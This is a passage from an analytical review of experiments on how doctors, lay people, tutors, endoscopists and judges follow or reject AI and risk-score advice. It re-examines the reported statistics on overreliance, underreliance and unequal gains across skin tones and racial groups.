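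The problem is worse for doctors. A doctor with an unaided accuracy of 11.5% who never looked at the AI's advice would still have about a 74% chance of misdiagnosing every case in which that advice was wrong. This also weakens the comparison with students. If students' unaided accuracy on those cases was just over 8%, and both groups ignored the AI, the share of "deferential" students would still be about 6.7 points higher than the share of "deferential" doctors. Adjusting for knowledge of skin disease removes some of that difference in skill, but probably not all of it.

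A second problem is that the unaided scores seem to cover all 12 photographs, including the two used to classify people as deferential. Suppose all lay people are equally skilled and equally suggestible, so that each is 70% accurate alone and gives up 30% of right answers when the AI disagrees. By chance, about a quarter of them would end up wrong on both wrong-advice cases and be classified as deferential. They would have been right at first on only 41% of those cases, compared with 80% for the others, because an answer that starts wrong usually stays wrong. Over all 12 photographs, the "deferential" group would then score 65.2% unaided and the others 71.7%, very close to the reported 65.8% and 72.5%. This effect of reusing cases is related to regression to the mean, and measuring unaided skill only on the ten right-advice photographs would avoid it.

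However, the final scores show that chance can't be the whole explanation. By definition, deferential lay people missed both cases where the AI was wrong, while each of the others got at least one right. With 12 photographs, one correct answer is worth 8.3 percentage points, yet the two groups' overall accuracy with AI differed by only 2.8 points. The deferential group must therefore have done better than the others when the AI was right, as one would expect of people who generally follow it more often. Real differences in deference also reduce the effect of reusing cases, so that effect may explain only part of the gap in unaided skill.

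Some lay people therefore deferred to the AI more than others did. Those who deferred more were plausibly also less skilled, like the weak quiz teams that relied on AI too much, but two cases per person are too few to establish this.

### Showing the advice first

Participants were more likely to defer to the AI when they saw its advice before making their own diagnosis. Among lay people, the share who deferred rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points. Among doctors, the increase was largest with text explanations, at 19.0 points.

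Neither increase was significant after adjustment. For doctors with text explanations, the adjusted increase was 12.1 points (confidence interval −4.4 to 28.6). Each order had only about 19 doctors with that display, so a difference of 19 points is about four people. With a plain diagnosis, the order made no difference to doctors. Final accuracy differed between the two orders by only 0.5 points for lay people and 2.0 for doctors.

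Xu and colleagues nevertheless want clinicians to commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Zewe adds a variant in which the AI then suggests other conditions to consider. The argument is that people who see the advice first tend to look for features that support it, and cannot easily recover the judgment they would have reached alone. This is reasonable, but committing first is not enough to protect lay people. The 21.1-point loss with text explanations came from lay people who had already given their own answer.

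Other experiments suggest that deciding before seeing the AI's advice also has a drawback. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises earlier work in which deciding first reduced reliance on wrong advice, but made experts less likely to use advice from an AI that was more accurate than they were.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it matters when users see the AI's advice. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's advice with the X-ray, while others recorded a provisional answer first. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely changed their provisional answers and found the AI less useful, though they took no longer. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but those who saw its advice immediately were only slightly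 more accurate than the others, because they also accepted more of its mistakes. For findings that could threaten the animal's life, the order had little effect.

Whether people should commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice therefore depends partly on how much more accurate the AI is than they are. If it is much more accurate, people who commit first can make more errors by rejecting its correct advice than they avoid by rejecting its wrong advice.

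Committing to a diagnosis before getting the AI's advice can also backfire if the AI is shown that diagnosis. In the skin-disease experiments the image model worked only from the photograph, but a doctor using a chatbot may well type in a suspected diagnosis. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave language models 61 published medical cases, first alone and then with a clinician's reasoning. When the clinician's list of diagnoses left out the right one, the models included it in their own lists 5.4 percentage points less often on average. For GPT-4o the fall was 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro barely changed. This happened even though the researchers had told the models to do their own analysis, so a clinician could easily mistake the influence of their own reasoning for independent agreement. To get the benefit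 of committing first, the clinician would have to record a diagnosis without showing it to the AI.

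## Skin tone: higher average accuracy and unequal gains across patients

The skin-disease experiments used photographs of both light and dark skin, so researchers can split the results by the patient's skin tone as well as by user. Some dermatology AI systems still do worse on darker skin, partly because their training images show too little of it, as *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy* notes. Even an AI that is equally accurate for everyone might not solve the problem, because doctors decide what to do with its advice and may use it better for some patients than for others.

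Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, tested this with 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors from 39 countries. They used 364 photographs of 46 diseases. Most showed one of eight main diseases, including eczema, Lyme disease and a rare cancer called cutaneous T-cell lymphoma.

For each photograph, a doctor entered up to three diagnoses. If the AI's diagnosis was not among them, the doctor saw it and could ignore it, add it to the list or put it first. The doctors learned the correct diagnosis after each photograph, so they could find out how often the AI was right.

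### Skin types and AI versions

The researchers grouped the photographs by skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale. *CAMEO* (2026) describes six types, ranging from very pale skin that burns in the sun instead of tanning (type I) to dark brown or black skin that does not burn (type VI). The photographs came mainly from online atlases, search engines and textbooks, so crowd workers estimated each patient's type by eye and dermatologists corrected the estimates. Groh and colleagues counted types I to IV as light and types V and VI, about a third of the photographs, as dark. They found similar results when they divided the scale at other points.

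Each doctor received one of two versions of the AI at random. One was a real image model that was right on 47% of the photographs. For the other, the researchers changed 65% of the model's wrong answers to right ones, which raised accuracy to 84%. On the eight main diseases, both versions were about as accurate on dark skin as on light skin. The weaker version was right on 56% of light-skin photographs and 58% of dark-skin ones, and the stronger version on 84% and 82%.

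### What doctors gained

Without AI, dermatologists included the right disease among their three diagnoses for 38% of photographs, and primary care doctors did so for 19%. Across all participants, accuracy was four percentage points lower for photographs of dark skin.

One reason is that many signs of disease look different on dark skin. Redness often appears purple, brown or grey, according to *CAMEO*. Doctors usually learn to recognise the ring-shaped rash of Lyme disease, for example, as red or pink. Even specialists listed Lyme disease as their first diagnosis 20 percentage points less often when the patient had dark skin. Familiarity also seems to matter, since generalists who saw mostly or only white patients were seven percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. Years of experience made no detectable difference to accuracy.

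With the weaker AI, specialists' first-choice diagnosis was right for 36% of photographs of the main diseases, up from 27%. Generalists' accuracy rose from 13% to 22%, also a gain of nine percentage points. But the accuracy gap between light and dark skin widened by five points among generalists (p = 0.008), with a margin of error of about four points either way. Among specialists it widened by only about one point, which could easily be due to chance.

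The table turns these results into approximate gains for each kind of patient, assuming that a third of the photographs showed dark skin.

| Gain in first-choice accuracy with the weaker AI | Light skin | Dark skin | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 9 points | 8 points | 9 points |
| Generalists | 11 points | 6 points | 9 points |
| Both | 10 points | 7 points | 9 points |

With the AI's help, diagnostic accuracy rose about half as much for generalists' dark-skinned patients as for their light-skinned patients. On average, the AI made these dark-skinned patients more likely to get the right diagnosis than before, but it left them further behind other patients. The gap is visible only when the results are split by both doctor and patient. A comparison of the two cohorts of doctors would show identical gains, and an audit of the AI alone would find no problem. A comparison of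 light and dark skin would show a three-point difference, but readers might blame all doctors for it.

First-choice accuracy depends heavily on screen design. When the button for putting the AI's suggestion first was at the bottom instead of the top, specialists using the AI were 12 points less accurate and generalists seven points less. A useful second measure is therefore whether the correct diagnosis appears anywhere on the doctor's list, including the AI's suggestion if the doctor added it. By that measure, the weaker AI raised specialists' accuracy from 37% to 60% and generalists' from 17% to 47%. The accuracy gap between skin tones again widened by five points among generalists, but this time the result was barely significant (p = 0.048). Among specialists, the gap narrowed by about three points.

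In direct tests, the AI's effect on the gap differed between the two cohorts by eight points on the full list (p = 0.034) and by four points on the first choice, which was not significant (p = 0.227). Groh says in Northwestern University's *Racial bias exists in photo-based medical diagnosis despite AI help* that specialists "don't have this AI-exacerbated bias", a stronger claim than these results support.

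The p-values also understate the uncertainty. Groh and colleagues accounted for each doctor making several diagnoses, but not for many doctors seeing the same photographs. Only about 90 photographs showed one of the main diseases on dark skin, so a few unusual ones could have affected the result.

Whether AI narrows or widens the gap can also depend on whether the gap is measured in relative or absolute terms. On the full list, generalists' accuracy on dark skin was about 78% of their accuracy on light skin without AI and about 82% with it, so the relative gap shrank slightly, but the number of extra patients with a missed diagnosis grew. On the first choice, the gap widened on both scales.

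### How equally accurate advice produced unequal gains

A correct suggestion improves a diagnosis only if the doctor accepts it and did not already have the right answer. Generalists could therefore have gained less on dark skin because they followed more wrong suggestions there, rejected more correct ones, or more often had the right diagnosis before the AI suggested it.

Wrong advice is the least likely explanation. When the AI was wrong, first-choice accuracy fell by only 1.2 points in each cohort. In MIT News' *Doctors have more difficulty diagnosing disease*, Groh says doctors are "pretty good" at rejecting wrong advice when their own diagnosis is right. But generalists had few right answers to lose, as in the experiment by Xu and colleagues. When all their own diagnoses were wrong, generalists put the AI's wrong suggestion first 14% of the time, compared with 10% for specialists.

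When accuracy was measured on the full list of diseases, wrong advice could not lower it, because adding a wrong disease to a list does not remove a right one. Wrong advice therefore cannot explain why the gap widened on this measure.

Rejected right advice could explain it. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how often generalists would have had to add the AI's right suggestions to produce the results:

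1. On light skin, the AI was right 56% of the time, and generalists' own lists lacked the right disease about 82% of the time. If these were independent, the AI offered a useful suggestion for about 46% of photographs. Generalists gained about 32 points, so they added about 69% of the useful suggestions.
2. On dark skin, the AI was right 58% of the time, and generalists' lists lacked the right disease about 86% of the time. The AI offered a useful suggestion for about 50% of photographs. Generalists gained about 27 points, so they added only about 54%.

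The AI and the doctors were probably right on many of the same cases, because both did best on typical ones. But if this overlap were the same size for light and dark skin, it would explain little of the gap in gains. Overlap could explain the whole gap only if the AI had duplicated generalists' knowledge far more often on dark skin, where they knew less. The most likely explanation is that generalists underrelied on the AI for patients with dark skin, so the inequality did not come mainly from overreliance.

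It is less clear why generalists rejected more of the correct advice. Groh and colleagues suggest that the AI prompts doctors to consider diseases they cannot rule out, and that generalists know less about what they can rule out on dark skin. But a doctor who cannot rule out a disease should be more willing to add it to the list. Groh also told Northwestern University that generalists accept suggestions that match patterns they know, which fits the results better. A generalist who expects a red ring might dismiss a correct suggestion of Lyme disease because the ring is brown.

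The evidence for this is indirect. Two thirds of generalists said they lacked enough training in diagnosing skin disease in non-white patients, compared with one third of specialists. That suggests a difference in knowledge, but generalists might also have trusted the AI less on dark skin, perhaps because they had heard that such systems are less accurate on it. The main results give acceptance rates by cohort but not by skin tone. The data are public, so another researcher could calculate the rates by skin tone and check whether generalists with few dark-skinned patients rejected correct advice most often.

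Referrals may also give patients some protection that diagnostic accuracy does not measure. Generalists were 4.4 percentage points more likely to refer dark-skinned patients to a dermatologist, so some of the patients they misdiagnosed would have had a second opinion.

### An experiment in which the gap narrowed

Xu and colleagues found the opposite pattern. With AI, the accuracy gap between light and dark skin fell from 3.2 to 1.7 points among lay people judging moles, and from 4.5 to 2.7 points among primary care doctors naming skin diseases. They had trained their AI to perform similarly on both skin tones. For moles, this reduced the AI's own accuracy gap from 9.1 points with ordinary training to 2.1.

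The published paper's abstract, as listed by Stanford University, states that the AI reduced the disparities in both groups, and Zewe reports the same. The statistical evidence for this is much weaker than those statements suggest. The next table shows the gaps adjusted for participants' characteristics, with 95% confidence intervals. It also includes the generalists from the earlier experiment for comparison.

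| First-choice accuracy, light skin minus dark | Without AI | With AI | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people, Xu and colleagues | 3.3 (0.9 to 5.7) | 1.7 (−0.7 to 4.1) | −1.6 |
| Doctors, Xu and colleagues | 4.6 (−0.4 to 9.5) | 2.9 (−2.0 to 7.9) | −1.7 (−8.7 to 5.3) |
| Generalists with the weaker AI, Groh and colleagues | About 3 | About 8 | +5 (about 1 to 9) |

Among lay people, the gap was statistically significant without AI but not with it, which does not show that it closed or even shrank. The interval for the gap with AI runs up to 4.1 points, more than the original gap of 3.3. Xu and colleagues also tested the change itself, which was not significant (p = 0.356). In that test they estimated that the gap widened by 0.6 points, but the same table shows it narrowing from 3.3 to 1.7, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

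The doctors' result is even less certain. Their initial gap was not significant, and the change could be anything from a narrowing of almost nine points to a widening of five, a range that includes the widening Groh and colleagues found. The two estimates for primary care doctors differ by 6.7 points, with a margin of error of about eight, so chance alone could explain the difference.

### Does the AI's accuracy decide the direction?

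Xu and colleagues, whose team includes Groh, think the experiments had different results because the AI in their own experiment was more accurate. Its advice was right about 79% of the time, while the gap in the earlier experiment widened with an AI that was right 47% of the time. They write that the gap narrowed among generalists who used the version that was right 84% of the time, but give no figure. They suggest that doctors using a less accurate AI accept more of its wrong answers, especially on difficult cases such as dark skin.

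That mechanism does not fit the earlier results, because wrong advice could not have widened the gap on the full list. A more accurate AI also does not narrow a gap by itself. If generalists kept adding 69% of useful suggestions on light skin and 54% on dark, the 84% version would widen the gap by more than nine points, because they would have more correct advice to reject.

Accuracy could still matter by changing how much doctors trust the AI. The two versions gave the same suggestion for 236 photographs. Generalists changed their list after 54% of those suggestions with the weaker version and 61% with the stronger one. Specialists did so after 40% and 47%, respectively. Because the advice was identical, the doctors were probably responding to how often the AI had been right on other photographs. The gap could narrow if greater trust made generalists accept more correct advice on dark skin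 in particular.

Complete deference would have the same effect, because if an AI is equally accurate for every patient, a person who always follows it is equally accurate for every patient too. Lay people followed the AI readily, which may be why their gap appeared to narrow. But this equality depends entirely on the AI, and lay people also lost a lot of accuracy when it was wrong.

Comparing the two experiments cannot show whether this explanation is right, because they also differed in the diseases they covered and in whether the AI explained its advice. A better test would use the earlier experiment, in which Groh and colleagues randomly assigned the two versions of the AI, and check whether the gap among generalists changed by a different amount with each version. The article's text gives the change only for the weaker version, so the explanation remains plausible but unproven.

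For their experiment, Xu and colleagues chose photographs on which the AI they had built for doctors was right about 79% of the time. In their full test, its accuracy on the four main diseases, counting each disease equally, was only 47.8% (48.7% on light skin and 43.1% on dark). If a less accurate AI does widen the gap, the gap could grow in a clinic that installed this one, even though it seemed to shrink in the experiment.

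## Tutors and endoscopists: experienced users who reject correct advice

The generalists in the skin-tone experiment probably rejected useful advice because they knew too little about dark skin. Researchers more often attribute that error to expertise. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier studies as showing that experts favour their own judgment even over better advice, while novices follow even poor advice.

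### Tutors and novices judging praise

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared 47 trained tutors with 48 novices (crowd workers who were not tutors). Each participant judged whether tutors' messages to students were effective praise. According to guidelines they had all studied beforehand, praise works best when it names a specific accomplishment and credits effort rather than ability. Two experienced tutors and a learning scientist had already decided the correct answers.

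Participants judged 20 messages without AI and 20 with each of four versions of an adviser that used GPT-4. One version gave only a verdict, and the others added highlighted words, written reasons or both. The AI was right on 16 of every 20 messages, including the first five, so that early mistakes wouldn't make participants lose confidence in it. The figures below for judgments made with AI are averages over the four versions.

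| Accuracy without AI → with AI | Tutors | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | 69.6% → 71.6% | 71.4% → 75.5% |
| AI right | 74.9% → 81.9% | 77.7% → 89.2% |
| AI wrong | 48.4% → 30.5% | 46.4% → 20.4% |

Without AI, novices and tutors were about equally accurate, even on the messages that the AI misjudged. The gap between them on those messages when they used AI therefore came mostly from how they responded to its advice. Novices with AI were right on only a fifth of those messages, but they were 3.9 points more accurate than tutors overall.

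The accuracy formula shows why the novices had higher overall accuracy despite being more over-reliant. They led by 7.3 points when the AI was right, and because it was right 80% of the time, this added 5.9 points to their overall lead. Tutors led by 10 points when the AI was wrong, which reduced the novices' overall lead by only 2 points. The ranking would reverse if the AI's accuracy, *a*, were below about 58%, the point at which 7.3 × *a* equals 10 × (1 − *a*).

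By then, however, neither cohort should be using the AI, because novices need it to be right about 69% of the time to do better with it than alone, and tutors about 72%. All these thresholds assume that people would treat a less accurate AI the same way, but they might well trust it less.

The tutors resisted wrong advice better than novices did because they took less advice of any kind, not because they were better at telling right advice from wrong. Correct AI advice removed about 28% of the errors that tutors would otherwise have made, and wrong advice led them to give up about 37% of their right answers. For novices, the figures were 52% and 56%.

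Chen and colleagues suggest that the tutors were sceptical of the AI or confident in their own expertise, but they measured neither. The tutors were also much younger (22 on average, compared with 39), so tutoring experience may not be the cause. With three of the four versions, tutors rejected significantly more correct advice and novices followed significantly more wrong advice. But AI did not raise novices' overall accuracy significantly more than tutors' (p = 0.34).

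### Endoscopists and the 16%

In Barrett's oesophagus, the lining of the gullet changes in a way that can lead to cancer. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, analysed how 22 endoscopists judged videos of the condition, first alone and then with an AI that marked suspicious areas. They report that the endoscopists disregarded correct AI advice and gave a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases.

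The data came from an earlier trial, described in *Influence of artificial intelligence on the diagnostic performance of endoscopists* (Meinikheim, Mendel and colleagues, 2024). The trial had six experts and 16 non-experts, all of whom were board-certified specialists. The later article lists four experts and 18 non-experts, but its own counts of decisions fit six and 16. The experts averaged 15 years of clinical practice and the non-experts ten, so even the non-experts were not beginners.

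The 16% is 165 out of all 1,034 decisions, including those where the AI was wrong and there was no correct advice to disregard. Where the AI was right, the share was 18.8%. The published table also expresses each cohort's errors as a percentage of everyone's decisions, giving 11.5% for non-experts and 4.4% for experts. Non-experts seem to ignore correct advice far more often, but only because they made nearly three quarters of the decisions. Dividing by each cohort's own decisions removes the difference:

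| | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answer despite right advice | 119 of 640 (19%) | 46 of 240 (19%) |
| Wrong first answer, corrected after right advice | 70 of 183 (38%) | 16 of 57 (28%) |
| Right first answer, abandoned after wrong advice | 15 of 52 (29%) | 5 of 18 (28%) |

The experts corrected fewer of their mistakes, which fits the usual view. But the difference of 10 points has a margin of error of about 14 points, even if all the decisions were independent. The experts showed no sign of resisting wrong advice better, although 18 decisions by six people are too few to rule out a difference.

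Roser and colleagues make a stronger claim, that experts were significantly more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct answer when the AI was also correct (p = 0.042). Their p-value matches a comparison of these cases as a share of all the changes each group made after correct advice, 5 of 21 for experts and 6 of 76 for non-experts. An exact test, which is safer with such small counts, gives p = 0.056. As a share of the correct answers each group could have abandoned, the rates were 2.7% for experts and 1.3% for non-experts, a difference that could easily be chance.

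They also estimate that "blind trust" in the AI would make around 16% more of the diagnoses correct, but this leaves out the 55 decisions in which the endoscopist was right and the AI was wrong. Always following the AI would have corrected 165 decisions and made those 55 wrong, raising accuracy by 10.6 points, from 74.5% to 85.1%. That is still a large gain, and many of the endoscopists could not explain why they had not followed the AI's advice. In interviews, they often said only that it "did not feel right".

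### Ear infections: both errors in the same people

In the experiment on ear infections, experience did not simply make people more sceptical, because the least experienced were not the most likely to follow both good and bad advice. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, 259 Swedish doctors and medical students classified 21 photographs of eardrums as showing a normal ear, fluid behind the eardrum or an acute infection. They then repeated the task with advice from an invented AI, which was right on 18 of the photographs (86%).

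Both of the experiment's indices are ratios. The students' automation-bias score of 1.4, for example, means that when the AI contradicted their right answers, they gave up 1.4 for every one they kept, or 58% of them. The last two rows of the table convert the indices to percentages this way.

| | Students | Up to 5 years' experience | 6–10 years | 11 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when AI right, without → with | 69% → 83% | 64% → 81% | 67% → 83% | 71% → 87% |
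| Accuracy when AI wrong, without → with | 35% → 17% | 40% → 24% | 42% → 27% | 56% → 36% |
| Right answers given up after wrong advice | 58% | 55% | 52% | 47% |
| Wrong answers not corrected after right advice | 52% | 50% | 43% | 40% |

Students did worst on both measures, probably because they had trouble telling good advice from bad. Doctors with up to five years of experience did next worst.

The most experienced doctors gave up nearly half of their right answers when the AI's advice differed, although the researchers write that wrong advice did not mislead these doctors. Their accuracy fell by 20 points, slightly more than the students' did, because they had started with more right answers.

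The evidence that students rejected more correct advice is stronger than the evidence that they followed more wrong advice. The gap in rejecting correct advice was 12 points between students and the most experienced doctors, with a margin of error of about 9 points if the decisions were independent. The gap in following wrong advice was 11 points, with a margin of about 17 points, and it was based on only three photographs, which were harder than the rest even without AI. The study's published counts of decisions also imply an overall accuracy of 70% with AI, not the reported 75%.

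### Strong teams and confident ones

In the quiz experiment, *AI, Take the Wheel*, 23 experienced players formed nine teams. For each question in the main part of the experiment, a team agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI systems and then gave its final answer. Accuracy rose from 42.8% to 81.7%. A team's skill at answering questions did not predict how well it used the AI.

That result is weak evidence because it comes from only nine teams, and with so few, the correlation would have to be about 0.67 or higher to be statistically significant. Weaker teams also chose their AI partners first, which may have given them better advice. In the same study, highly skilled players were better calibrated, with a calibration gap of 8% compared with 22% for less skilled players, so skill may bring some of the self-knowledge needed to use AI well.

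Confidence had a much clearer effect. Teams that were sure of a wrong answer missed 30 of 178 chances to adopt a right one from the AI, while unsure teams missed 9 of 820. In 31 cases, one AI gave the same wrong answer as the team and the other gave the right one. Teams kept their wrong answer in 20 of these cases, which account for about half of all the missed chances. An expert who consults a second AI system could likewise keep a wrong answer when one of the two systems agrees with it.

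### When underreliance costs more

Whether the tutors' scepticism costs more than the novices' trust depends on how often the AI is right and how bad each mistake is. Let *R* be the cost of a wrong decision made despite right advice, and *F* the cost of a wrong decision made after wrong advice. Using the tutoring results, the extra cost per 100 messages is:

- for tutors, from rejecting right advice: *a* × 7.3 × *R*
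- for novices, from following wrong advice: (1 − *a*) × 10 × *F*

The tutors' errors do more harm in total unless *F* is large enough compared with *R*. The last column of the next table gives the ratio at which the two totals are equal.

| AI accuracy | Tutors' extra errors per 1,000 messages | Novices' extra errors per 1,000 messages | *F* ÷ *R* at which costs are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 44 | 40 | 1.1 |
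| 80% | 59 | 20 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 66 | 10 | 6.6 |
| 95% | 70 | 5 | 14 |

If the AI is right 80% of the time, the tutors' scepticism therefore does more harm than trust would, unless following wrong advice is about three times as harmful as rejecting right advice. The cohorts already differed somewhat without AI, and subtracting that difference lowers this ratio to about 2.3. These numbers apply only to this task, but the ratio rises steeply with AI accuracy wherever sceptical users make more errors when the advice is right and trusting users make more when it is wrong.

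Counting errors can also suggest the wrong remedy. Always following the AI would have raised the novices' accuracy from 75.5% to 80%, but about two thirds of their mistakes with AI came from wrong advice, which suggests that they should have followed it less. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem by measuring lost payoff instead of counting errors. It compares users with an ideal decision-maker who sees both the user's own answer and the AI's, and divides the shortfall into *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Telling novices to be more sceptical does not reduce discrimination loss and could increase reliance loss.

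An expert's scepticism can improve accuracy if the expert has evidence that the AI lacks. In the mathematical model in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), a person who perfectly combines their own evidence with the AI's is more accurate than either would be alone, unless the AI's evidence already includes everything the person knows. But real experts often combine the two badly, like the radiologists who gave the AI too little weight and were still misled by it.

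#### What each mistake does

Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025) studied 61 community health workers in rural India and argue, in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, that overreliance is a more serious error than rejecting correct advice. A worker who rejects a chatbot's correct answer falls back on training, supervisors and colleagues, so at worst the chatbot has added nothing, but one who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose.

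This is a good argument for caution when deciding whether to introduce a tool, because overreliance can harm patients who would have been safe without it. The argument is weaker once the tool is available. If a health worker ignores correct advice to refer a woman for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, it doesn't help her that the same error would have happened without the tool. How safe it is to reject advice depends on how good the usual care is, and these workers often have limited training and wait a long time for expert help.

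In the Barrett's trial, the experts' scepticism led to more missed lesions and more false alarms than if they had always followed the AI. The AI alone detected 92.2% of the cancerous and precancerous lesions and correctly cleared 68.9% of the harmless cases, while the experts using it detected 85.0% and cleared 58.9%. The result might not hold elsewhere, since all the videos came from one hospital, where some of the AI's developers worked.

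The harm from overreliance also depends on the error. Of the AI's 18 errors on the 96 videos in the trial, 14 were false alarms and four were missed lesions. A doctor who follows a false alarm takes an unnecessary tissue sample, but one who accepts a wrong all-clear may leave a cancer to grow. With ear infections, some of the harm falls on other people, because doctors who mistake fluid for an acute infection may prescribe needless antibiotics, which contribute to antibiotic resistance.

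These comparisons depend on the AI's accuracy for the people concerned, which may be well below its average. If the AI in the tutoring experiment were right on only half the messages from some group of tutors, novices would be about 7 points less accurate on those messages with it than without it, and trained tutors about 5 points less accurate.

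## Risk scores in courts and child welfare: advice followed differently for different people

Researchers can compare the harm from rejecting good advice with the harm from following bad advice only if they know which decisions were wrong. Judges and child-welfare staff often never find out. If a judge jails someone whom a risk score rated as safe, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Many researchers therefore test whether officials follow the same score equally often for different people. If they don't, a score that is itself even-handed can still lead to unequal treatment. Similarly, dermatology AI that was equally accurate on light and dark skin helped generalists' dark-skinned patients less.

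### What a risk score predicts and what the official decides

A pretrial risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit a new offence if released before trial. A sentencing score estimates how likely a convicted person is to reoffend. Many of these scores are much simpler than the image models used in medicine. Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. From March 2011 to June 2013, it used a single checklist. As Albright (2025) describes in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, a court officer answered yes-or-no questions, mostly about the defendant's criminal history, and added up the points. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The officer then phoned a judge, who could hear the risk level but not the points, and decided within a few minutes.

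A score is only a prediction, and someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. In June 2011 Kentucky's legislature recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, a sum that a defendant must post to leave jail. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32% of cases. Judges could still override the recommendation, and only had to give an officer a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

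### Outcomes that nobody sees

When a judge jails a defendant whom the score rated as low risk, nobody can see whether the defendant would have stayed out of trouble if released, so nobody can tell whether the judge rejected good advice or caught an error. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem* because the decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. It also affects child welfare. Abuse may stay hidden when hotline staff decide not to investigate a family, and when the county removes a child, nobody sees what would have happened at home.

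Checking only the people whom judges released does not solve the problem, because those they jailed may be more dangerous than released defendants with the same score. A judge may have jailed them because of something the score left out, such as a threat to a witness.

Researchers can compare how officials treat people with the same score without deciding whether the official or the score was right. If judges follow a recommendation more often for one group than for another, they are treating the groups unequally, whichever decisions were correct. They may still have a legitimate reason, because people with the same score can differ in ways that a judge can see.

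### Kentucky judges and the same recommendation

In an earlier version of the Kentucky study, Albright (2024) compared how much the new recommendation changed decisions for white and Black defendants. The method, *difference in differences*, takes the change in leniency among defendants who scored below 14 and subtracts the change among those who scored 14 or more, for whom judges received no recommendation. Anything that affected all defendants equally, such as crowded jails, cancels out. Albright also adjusted for the exact score, the charge, the judge and the county.

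| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 119,427 | 22,662 |
| No money bail, before the recommendation | 31.2% | 29.8% |
| Effect of the recommendation | +17.5 points | +9.4 points |

The recommendation helped Black defendants about half as much as white defendants. The difference of 8 points has a margin of error of about 7, so it is fairly certain that the recommendation helped Black defendants less, but not how much less. Some gap would have appeared even if judges had followed every recommendation, because Black defendants had higher scores on average. Albright estimates that gap at 3.3 points across all cases, while the actual gap was 9.3.

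Most of the difference arose between judges. Those who heard more cases with Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. This can produce a racial gap even if no judge treats two similar defendants differently. For example, two judges might each hear 1,000 cases. The first has 900 white and 100 Black defendants and follows the recommendation 60% of the time for both groups. The second has 600 white and 400 Black defendants and follows it 30% of the time for both. Overall, white defendants benefit from the recommendation in 48% of cases and Black defendants in 36%. Both judges already treat Black and white defendants alike, so training them to do so would not close the gap.

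Judges may also have treated defendants differently within their own courts. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises Albright's 2019 results as showing that judges complied more with risk scores in whiter counties and overrode low and moderate ratings more often for Black defendants.

Albright suggests that judges followed the recommendation partly because it shifted blame. If a defendant commits a crime after a release that the legislature recommended, the judge can blame the legislature. In support of this, Albright estimates that judges already used the risk levels in about 80% of cases before the reform, so the recommendation gave them little new information, yet lenient decisions became much more common. Judges in racially mixed places may have felt that the recommendation protected them less from political blame, but Albright did not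 measure how judges felt. The April 2025 version of the paper has no section on race, so the racial result depends on the earlier draft.

Judges also very often ignored the recommendation. According to a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), following it in every case would have raised the release rate among low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points. The rate actually rose by four, from 63% to 67%. It rose less than the use of lenient bail did, probably in part because many defendants given money bail had been paying it and going home anyway.

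### Virginia judges and young offenders

People sometimes override a risk score because they have a different aim. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied what happened when Virginia gave judges risk scores for sentencing people convicted of felonies. Judges changed their sentences in response, but they systematically departed from the recommendations. In the 2019 version, Stevenson and Doleac report that people with high scores received longer sentences and people with low scores received shorter ones, but that judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending.

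Youth is a strong predictor of reoffending, but courts have long treated it as a reason for mercy because they consider young people less to blame. A judge who gives a short sentence to a 19-year-old scored as high-risk may agree with the prediction and still reject the recommendation. That decision counts as underreliance only if preventing crime is the sole purpose of a sentence.

Albright cites Stevenson and Doleac's work as evidence that judges may be more lenient towards white defendants than Black defendants with the same score. Stevenson reports racial disparities both in the Virginia score and in how judges applied it, in the abstract for Harvard School of Public Health's *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021).

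Stevenson and Doleac looked at the scores' total effect on crime and imprisonment, so they did not have to judge whether each override was right. They detected no improvement in public safety and no fall in incarceration, although the state had told judges that the scores were meant to reduce the prison population. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

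Researchers can use randomization to measure whether a score reduces errors, even when many outcomes are unseen. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score based on age and criminal history. The judge chose between cash bail and release on a promise to return to court. In 948 of the 1,891 cases, chosen at random, the judge saw the PSA and its recommendation.

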